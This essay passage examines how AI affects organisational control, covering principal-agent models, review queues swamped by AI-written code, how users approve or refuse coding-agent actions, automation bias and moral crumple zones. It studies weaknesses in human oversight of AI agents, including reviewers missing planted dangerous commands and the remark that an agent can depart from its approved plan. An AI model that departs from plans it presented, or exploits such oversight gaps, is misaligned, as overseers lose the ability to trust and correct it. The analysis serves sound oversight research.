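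The worker makes less effort when the AI has the final say, because the AI often makes his work irrelevant. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel. Even with the final say, he makes less effort than he would without AI, since he can fall back on its recommendation. Better AI makes both problems worse, so the principal may be better off with a weaker system, or with none.

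Suppose that the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the worker's favourite is worth 90 to her, while he gets half as much from her favourite as from his own. With the simplest cost of effort that Athey and colleagues consider, a worker without AI always becomes informed, and she gets 90. Now she adds an AI that finds her favourite 40% of the time:

- If the AI has the final say, the worker becomes informed only 60% of the time. She gets 40 from the AI's choices and 0.6 × 0.6 × 90 = 32.4 from his, or 72.4 in all.
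- If the worker has the final say, he becomes informed 80% of the time. She gets 72 from his choices and 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 from the AI's, or 80 in all.

She would have done better without the AI in either case. An AI with the final say would have to find her favourite about 89% of the time before she was better off than with the worker alone. (The 2020 working paper also gives a shortcut for this cost of effort that would hand the decision to the AI here, but the shortcut has the ratio of the worker's two effort levels upside down. The paper's payoff formulas give the figures above.)

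Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that a principal might want. A replacement AI is good enough to make the decision itself, and the principal wants it to be as good as possible. An augmentation AI advises a worker who keeps the final say. An unreliable AI makes the decision, but the principal deliberately leaves it worse than it could be so that the worker stays alert. An antagonistic AI makes recommendations the worker dislikes, so that he works hard to avoid needing them. A bank would probably struggle to justify either of the last two to its regulator. The paper is purely theoretical and does not establish how strongly people respond to better AI.

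Athey and colleagues give the AI to the principal, whereas the lender's AI agent follows the product team's instructions. This difference is important for central control, and the same technology can serve either side. If the lender's committee used its own AI system to examine every proposal, and this raised *E* back to 0.6, the team's proposals would prevail with probability 0.36 instead of 0.81, even with the team still using AI.

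*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents a model in which people delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. Slides on the same work (Gans, 2018) consider the possibility that a person's judgement gets worse as they have to monitor more kinds of situation.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the problem of effort from one worker to a whole community. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People who investigate their own cases also add a little to the general knowledge. AI agents that recommend what to do in each case replace some of that investigation, so less general knowledge accumulates. The model is about society, but a similar loss could occur in a company. If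 the product team stopped looking into why particular customers defaulted, eventually nobody would be able to explain defaults to the committee.

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can also complement human effort, citing a study of customer service agents at a large firm and AI's role in protein design. Whether a given tool leads people to investigate more or less is an empirical question.

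### The case that AI strengthens the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) contains the most developed argument that AI will centralise decisions. It is a reply to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it is hard to put into words. If only a shopkeeper knows what her customers will want tomorrow, she has to be the one who decides what to stock. In their slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson state the underlying principle as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making". The slides list Hitzig's affiliations as OpenAI and Harvard.

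Companies can follow this principle by moving decisions to the people who have the knowledge or by moving the knowledge to the decision-makers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes the second option much easier. AI can learn from records and examples what a skilled employee could never have written down, and the result can be copied to headquarters almost for free. It also lets headquarters process far more information at once, so the limits of the human mind are less of an obstacle.

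In a model with a headquarters and several local managers, the best owner of the assets the managers use depends mainly on two quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the assets together. The second, *a*, is the proportion of that effort's value, before the gain from coordination, that the manager could produce alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3*a*. This assumes that managers can pass their local knowledge to headquarters. If they can't, headquarters would own assets it doesn't know how to use, so the managers should own them instead.

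With *N* managers and a headquarters that can coordinate only *K* of their operations, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a company with 20 branches, where headquarters can coordinate five and *a* is 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the value of a manager's effort by 4.9 to guarantee that centralising was worthwhile. If AI let headquarters coordinate all 20, a factor of 1.22 would be enough.

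Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with cases from retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Both cases show that information technology less capable than current AI can centralise decisions inside a firm.

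Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's wider evidence is less relevant. The four largest American retailers increased their market share from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but a big chain may give its branch managers a lot of freedom or none. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave testing whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions to future research. They are also writing about what they call transformative AI, which could do all the cognitive work that people can. They accept that rare cases, slow communication links and laws requiring human judgement could keep some decisions local.

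A bigger difficulty for the lender is that its headquarters already owns everything. The figures that would have revealed the problem were in the lender's own database, and anyone on the committee could have asked for them. AI can make local knowledge transferable without anyone at the centre receiving or reading it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that the centre could know more, but whether it does depends on *E*, and therefore on whether somebody uses AI to run checks for the teams or for the committee.

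In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local operators. He points out that a franchise's manual often already covers the local routines, while headquarters holds the knowledge that is hard to write down, about marketing and supply chains. AI could give a franchisee that knowledge and make headquarters less necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but expect coordination to favor central control when operations depend heavily on one another.

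Goldfarb also cites a 2025 experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge, and a survey in which 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. If anyone can use the technology, headquarters gains no advantage over others from having it. He doesn't assume that wider access is good, since people who will misuse powerful tools will also have them.

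### What earlier technology did to managers' autonomy

There is better evidence on older technology. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013, published in *Management Science* in 2014), Bloom, Garicano and colleagues argue that economists were wrong to treat the two technologies as one. Easier access to information lets people solve more problems alone, as when a nurse with a good database makes a diagnosis that once needed a doctor. Easier communication lets them ask their superiors instead. Ambassadors, for example, used to decide on war and peace because instructions from home took so long to arrive, but now they wait for those instructions.

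Bloom and colleagues studied up to 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. Interviewers asked how much freedom plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and the researchers matched the answers to data on each firm's software and networks. Firms with enterprise resource planning software, which puts information on orders, stocks, staff and finance into one system, gave their plant managers 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy. Firms with internal data networks gave them less autonomy, by about the same amount.

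Firms that trust their managers may also be more inclined to buy planning software. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the largest supplier of such software is based, because nearby firms were more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to how they were run. For networks, they used differences in telecommunications prices. The results pointed in the same direction, though the researchers concede that these methods had less statistical power than they wanted.

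The findings are hard to explain if delegation depends only on who knows more. Bloom and colleagues note that if both technologies simply kept headquarters better informed, both should have led to more centralisation. The planning software instead led to less, even though headquarters could use it too.

AI does both jobs. An employee can ask it how to handle an unusual case instead of asking a superior, and a superior can have it summarise what every branch did yesterday. It also takes over routine decisions, which Bloom and colleagues discuss under automation, and so leaves fewer for the employee to make. The results from these plants therefore aren't enough to predict AI's effect, but they are a good reason to ask what a particular system is for before predicting who will gain power from it.

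### Discretion moves to the people who design the system

When software takes over routine decisions, somebody still has to decide how it should make them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described this change in large public agencies. Street-level bureaucrats, the officials who dealt with citizens in person, used to have considerable discretion over individual cases. In some agencies, which the paper called system-level bureaucracies, these officials had disappeared, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the term to organisations that use data science to decide where and how to intervene.

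The change has advantages. An applicant's result no longer depends on which official is on duty, and Bovens and Zouridis even say that technology had virtually perfected the implementation of the law. But they also ask what limits the discretion of the new system-level officials, and how an agency can treat people fairly in difficult cases. Someone who turns a vague legal phrase into a precise rule settles thousands of cases that officials might otherwise have judged differently, and may never meet the people affected.

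The lender has gone through the same change. One instruction now applies to every plumber with irregular income, whereas before, each of four hundred underwriters could have made an exception. In this sense, the lender's decisions are far more centralised, but they have moved to the product team, and the executive committee has no more control over them than before. Much of the disagreement over whether AI centralises comes from treating the concentration of decisions as the same thing as control by the governing body. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether decisions move away from the people on the spot, and they may well be right that they do. Central control also requires that the governing body can direct whoever makes those decisions instead.

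### When to expect each direction

A governing body has fewer decisions to check in a system-level organisation than in a street-level one. If the lender's agent makes 200,000 changes to limits every month and the product team changes the agent's instructions twelve times a year, a committee can't examine a meaningful share of the limit changes, but it can examine all twelve changes to the instructions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, volume lowers *E* only if the centre tries to check outputs one by one. The centre can raise *E* by checking the rules that produce those outputs, provided that it tests each rule change on real customers' records. The committee would have learned very little from reading the instruction alone, because giving more weight to regular monthly pay sounds harmless.

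AI should therefore strengthen the governing body where a few shared systems make most of the decisions, those systems rarely change, and the records show how each change affects different groups of people. It also helps if the governing body has its own tools for examining those records and can stop a system without much disruption. The gain is largest where decisions in one part of the business affect the others. For example, the lender's total exposure to bad loans depends on every limit it sets.

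Control is likely to move away from the governing body when each team has its own agents and rewrites their instructions weekly, or when important knowledge is never recorded. Pressure to act quickly adds to this shift, as does relying on a system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. The shift matters more the further a team's objectives differ from the governing body's. For example, a team whose bonus depends on growth will use its real authority to pursue growth.

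Many organisations will see both. A bank might run credit decisions through one system that its board examines closely, while its staff use dozens of AI tools the board has never heard of.

Firms' reports from 2026 fit the second half of that description better. In IBM's survey and CIO.com's interviews, business teams were introducing systems ahead of the IT department and the formal process. This is evidence that decisions to introduce systems are becoming dispersed, but it provides little evidence about who decides what the systems do afterwards, and the IT department is not the governing body. In the retail cases, decision power moved towards headquarters, but those cases are decades old. A direct answer would require something like the plant survey by Bloom and colleagues, repeated before and after firms adopt AI agents.

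A company could start by counting how often its committee changes or rejects what teams propose, one of several measures of real authority that Aghion and Tirole suggest. They warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. If a committee approved all 60 proposals it received last year, it may have been too busy to read them, or it may have so much influence that nobody sent it one it would reject. The company could probably find out which by asking committee members to explain three of the approvals.

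## How human review falls behind the volume of AI work

A committee that approves every proposal may not have time to read them. AI makes this more likely because it often speeds up the work that needs review more than it does the reviewers. Managers can miss the danger because a review process works well until it is close to capacity and then slows down abruptly.

### A queue near its limit

Suppose that a committee can review 40 cases a week. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average time between a case's arrival and the end of its review, in weeks, is then

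1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 30 arrivals a week, a case takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 39, it takes a whole week, so a 30% increase in workload makes the delay ten times as long. Cases tend to arrive in bunches, and a committee can't use Monday's idle hours to handle a rush on Thursday. The less idle time it has, the longer it takes to recover from each rush.

| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time to finish a case |
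|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.05 weeks |
| 30 | 75% | 0.1 weeks |
| 36 | 90% | 0.25 weeks |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 week |
| 80 | 200% | Grows without limit |

At 80 arrivals a week, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. If the committee reviews every case at its usual pace, the backlog grows by 40 cases a week. After three months, a new case joins a queue of 520, which is 13 weeks of work. The committee could instead leave half the cases unreviewed or spend half as long on each one. Shorter reviews are the hardest outcome to detect because the records still show a completed review for every case.

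Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that human review can keep up only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time reviewers have. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

When a committee is overloaded, its record of mistakes caught also doesn't show how many more it is missing. Suppose that 5% of cases contain a serious mistake and a proper review catches 90% of them. With 40 cases a week, the committee catches 1.8 mistakes on average and misses 0.2. With 80 cases, of which it reviews half, it still catches 1.8 but misses 2.2, eleven times as many as before. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, so this committee would have no obvious reason to ask for help.

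Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the volume of work keeps growing. In Naito's model, when volume grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left. The model is purely theoretical, and its result depends on capacity growing more slowly than volume. If better tools let reviewers' capacity grow at the same percentage rate as the work, the overload would not occur.

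Naito writes about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which have little control over how much people send them. A company's management has much more control over the amount of work it receives, since it sets its teams' targets.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements come from software, where changes and reviews usually leave a record. A developer proposes a change to the code, a colleague traditionally reviews it, and somebody then merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of changes merged per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from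 January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from proposing 21 changes a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the count of changes understates the extra work.

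The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer changes, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

People reviewed much more, even though these percentages make it look like less. The table below combines the shares with the growth in volume, scaled to 100 changes at the start. This rough calculation assumes that the shares and the volume have the same starting period. The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

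| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The staff commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, and half of all changes were approved this way even before the mandate. But a reviewer who approves twice as many changes without commenting on more of them is probably reading less closely.

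The waiting times fit the queue model. At the worst point in 2025, a tenth of all changes took more than about 66 hours from the first work on them to a final decision. This figure later fell. For changes that received a commented human review, it rose from 63 hours before the volume increased sharply to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to a smaller share of changes joining the queue for these fuller reviews. The company was routing more changes around that queue, and late in the period it began to use AI review and automatic approval for some of them.

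When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. This suggests that reviewers were short of time and had not simply decided to trust AI.

The company may have lost little by reviewing less. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers made more bug fixes after their AI-written changes, but they also added more new features, by about the same proportion, so they were probably just busier. If the old reviews rarely caught anything important, skipping some was sensible. He and colleagues warn that these measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and the rate of reversals does not measure whether anyone still understands it.

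The site was unusually favourable to AI because the company paid for the tools without a cap and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, and reviewers at a typical company probably face a smaller surge.

Nobody randomised the adoption of AI either. Developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The main estimate is that AI itself multiplied their output by about 1.5, though stricter methods give lower estimates. The evidence on review is even weaker at isolating AI's effect, because it consists of trends at one company, with no comparison group to separate that effect from those of other policy changes over the same months.

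The official measure, merged changes per engineer, rose to its target but didn't track the shift from human to automated review. This omission is the most important detail for central control, because anyone who relied on that number would have seen only success. The study doesn't establish what the company's leaders knew from other sources.

### Conflicting evidence from open-source software

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers elsewhere are becoming less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects over seven months of 2025. From the earlier to the later part of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Approval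 of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Having too much to review would explain the longer waits and fewer comments. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code was improving, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. This is compatible with Yu's result, although Agarwal and colleagues present the two as opposites. Yu's records end in July 2025, around when the decline began, and cover only changes that somebody reviewed. Projects may have started to review more agent-written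 changes while each review became more cursory.

Measured review rates also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects and found that 84% had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. They included unmerged changes in this count, and they note that people may read a change without leaving a record. A board that asks how much of its AI-written code goes unreviewed could therefore get very different honest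 answers.

### What people approve and what they refuse

An AI agent can also ask for permission before each action, which creates many more reviews, most of them tiny. Anthropic has published figures on how people handle these requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. The figures come from the company's own records, and it has a commercial interest in people letting the agent work without interruption.

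According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

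The study compares users with different amounts of experience, so part of the difference may come from who keeps using the agent. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Any of them who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, and people who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all requests were harmless, so the 3% rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

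The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through.

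The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of the requests with the automated check. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, which is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on asking people the same kind of question all day.

Plans probably get more scrutiny because they come less often and describe what the agent would do in terms the user cares about. The 39% shows that these users were still making decisions, but it doesn't measure dangers avoided, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste.

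### Approving every step or monitoring the work

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its own experiment supports the second claim, since a person who catches one dangerous command in twenty provides very little control, however many approvals the log contains. Reviewers would use their attention better by concentrating on plans instead of approving each command, much as the lender's committee should examine twelve changes of instructions instead of 200,000 credit limits.

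The evidence that people monitor agents is weaker. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked at the agents' reasoning unprompted. They gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. This can work well, and one developer read and approved every line. But several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, though an agent can depart from its plan. Even after a plan is approved, someone or something therefore has to check that the agent followed it.

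The interruptions in Anthropic's data are also weak evidence of supervision, because many came from people trying to get their work done. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many. In separate data on how Anthropic's customers use its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This is partly because complex tasks have more steps to approve, but people still seem to be least involved where a mistake would be hardest to spot.

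Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing automation erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less its operator knows about what is going on, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. People who approve requests all day suffer from both this and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But people who monitor depend more on their own alertness because, unlike approvers, they get no prompt to look.

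Whether an organisation loses control when it moves from approval to monitoring depends first on whether it can undo mistakes. A reviewer who must approve an action can stop a mistake before it has any effect, whereas monitoring relies on somebody noticing in time. If the lender's agent wrongly cuts a customer's credit limit, the lender can restore it the next day with little harm done, but not if the customer's card has been declined for three weeks. If the agent wrongly grants a large increase, the customer may already have spent the money before anyone notices. The lender therefore has good reason to keep human approval for large increases and monitor the rest, provided that someone checks the right figures, but nobody was checking limits by type of employment.

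Anthropic's figures describe individual users choosing how much to approve. If 500 developers at a company each make that choice, the company changes how it supervises its AI agents without its governing body deciding anything. Even if every choice is reasonable, this is a loss of central control, because real authority over the level of supervision has passed to the people doing the work.

A governing body can regain control over review by matching the volume of work to the time reviewers have. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows the system, pauses its less important agents or adds reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people handle those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do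 serious damage. The paper also recommends planting known faults among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. The same test would work on automated checks, and its results would be a better measure of a board's control than the number of approvals.

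## What a human sign-off adds, and who takes the blame

Even a reviewer with a manageable workload may add very little. If the lender's case reviewer approves a credit limit that she can't properly check, the customer still gets the limit the AI agent proposed, but the lender can now blame her if it goes wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

A sign-off is a control only if it can improve decisions. For that, the reviewer needs information, time, competence, the power to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out similar conditions. It recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers when their output is measured.

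Suppose the case reviewer gets 140 proposed increases in a seven-hour day, and a proper check of each takes ten minutes. She can approve an increase with one click, but to refuse it she has to write a justification, which the product team can dispute. Her manager tracks how many cases she closes.

| Need | What the case reviewer has | Does she have enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One customer's file and the agent's reasons, but nothing about other customers or the agent's past mistakes | In part |
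| Time | Three minutes per case | No |
| Competence | Experience of lending, but no training on how the agent goes wrong | In part |
| Power to refuse | The final say on every large increase | Yes |
| No penalty for refusing | Extra work, a possible dispute and fewer closed cases | No |

The lender could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every large increase. But it fully meets only one requirement, which is that the reviewer can refuse an increase, and she has little time or incentive to do so.

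### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead people either to do nothing because the system raised no alarm or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews research on both errors and concludes that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the output. Explanations can worsen it, since some studies found that people trust a recommendation more when it comes with reasons, even if it is wrong. The agent's statement of reasons could therefore make the case reviewer less likely to spot a mistake.

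Effort also affects whether people correct AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A reviewer who can approve a decision with one click but must write an argument to refuse it faces the same problem.

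Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work.

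Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment close to the lender's situation. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The advice came from either a system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The professionals followed advice from either system about 55% of the time, so their oversight did not filter out the discriminatory advice.

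According to EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, the people overseeing the system "largely ignored AI advice". They tended to accept it when it matched their own preferences, such as for candidates similar to themselves. EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Improving the system therefore helped somewhat, but relying on people to correct it did not.

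### When overriding the machine helps

Green also reports that when people do override algorithms, they usually make the decision worse. Even a reviewer with good judgement can do this, because most of the proposals she sees are sound.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed increases are mistakes. The reviewer refuses 40% of the mistakes and 4% of the sound proposals, which makes her ten times as likely to refuse a bad one. She stops 20 mistakes, misses 30 and refuses 38 sound increases, so about two-thirds of her refusals are wrong.

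Her work may still be worthwhile. Leaving aside her salary, it reduces the total harm if approving a bad increase costs more than 1.9 times as much as refusing a sound one. For a lender it might well, since a default can cost far more than the interest lost on a refused increase.

Many studies of people working with algorithms instead test whether people decide better with an algorithm's help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. In that experiment, giving people the final say over the algorithm therefore reduced accuracy.

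The review also covers a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found fewer incarcerations where courts used risk assessments, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If courts had jailed half of defendants before adopting the tools, that ratio would mean they jailed about 39% afterwards. This is evidence about introducing the tools, and it doesn't isolate what judges contributed by reviewing the output.

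Other studies show people improving on the machine:

- In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people with no financial expertise made loan decisions with an AI system. Their decisions were consistently fairer than the AI's alone. Telling them about the model's biases helped, but adding explanations to those warnings did not make the decisions any fairer.
- In a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed correct advice significantly more often than incorrect advice. They became worse at telling the two apart when the system also showed them predicted outcomes.
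- Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff managed to override many of the algorithm's errors.

The loan study used partly synthetic data, so it can't measure how accurate the decisions were. Its participants, like the lender's case reviewer, also saw one applicant at a time, which makes it hard to notice how a system treats a whole group.

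A reviewer is most useful when she has relevant information that the system lacks. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations. When researchers gave a model more information, it got better at predicting these judges' decisions and worse at predicting the decisions of judges who underperformed. This suggests that the better judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

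*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers what happens when a lender's model flags its own prediction as uncertain and passes the case to a person. A loan officer who understands seasonal work might approve a plumber whom the model wrongly rated as risky. Another officer might, out of prejudice, reject a plumber whom the model would have accepted. If such refusals fall mostly on a protected group, that group ends up worse off than under the model alone.

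Making reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which this worked, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. A company that chooses its review software based on which version staff like best may therefore pick the one that protects it least.

### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

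Green's larger objection is that rules requiring human oversight can make flawed systems acceptable. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others require officials to keep their discretion, or demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

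One of his examples is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score has to influence sentences in order to improve them, and there is no reason to use one that can only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway.

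Some guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the machine too often. But a high rate of overrides doesn't show that the review is good. The reviewer in the earlier example refused 58 increases, and 38 of those refusals were wrong. Pressure to refuse more might only produce more wrong refusals. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

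He proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and include evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this before the agency could use the system. A company could apply the same idea internally. The lender's executive committee may have approved the agent partly because a person would check large increases. The committee could have asked how many mistakes that person catches, which the lender could measure by planting some in the cases the person checks.

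This would return the decision to the people with power over the whole system. But Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. Much of his evidence comes from criminal justice and experiments with lay participants, and the 2025 survey suggests that experts do better on familiar tasks. A reviewer who catches only 40% of mistakes can also be worth having when each mistake is serious, as long as nobody treats her review as proof that the system is safe.

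### The moral crumple zone

Green warns that oversight rules move accountability from the leaders who shape a system to the frontline staff who have little power over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such staff to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

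One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled.

The design made it harder to recover. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

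The official investigation listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. A typical CNN report mentioned this only in its second half.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish argues that blaming only them hides the decisions that left them so badly prepared. Because of automation, the two junior pilots had little practice at flying by hand, yet they had to take over in an emergency. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave them the specified time to take control, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially fail.

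On 21 May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) objects that the conviction contradicts the investigating judges' decision in 2019 to dismiss the case.

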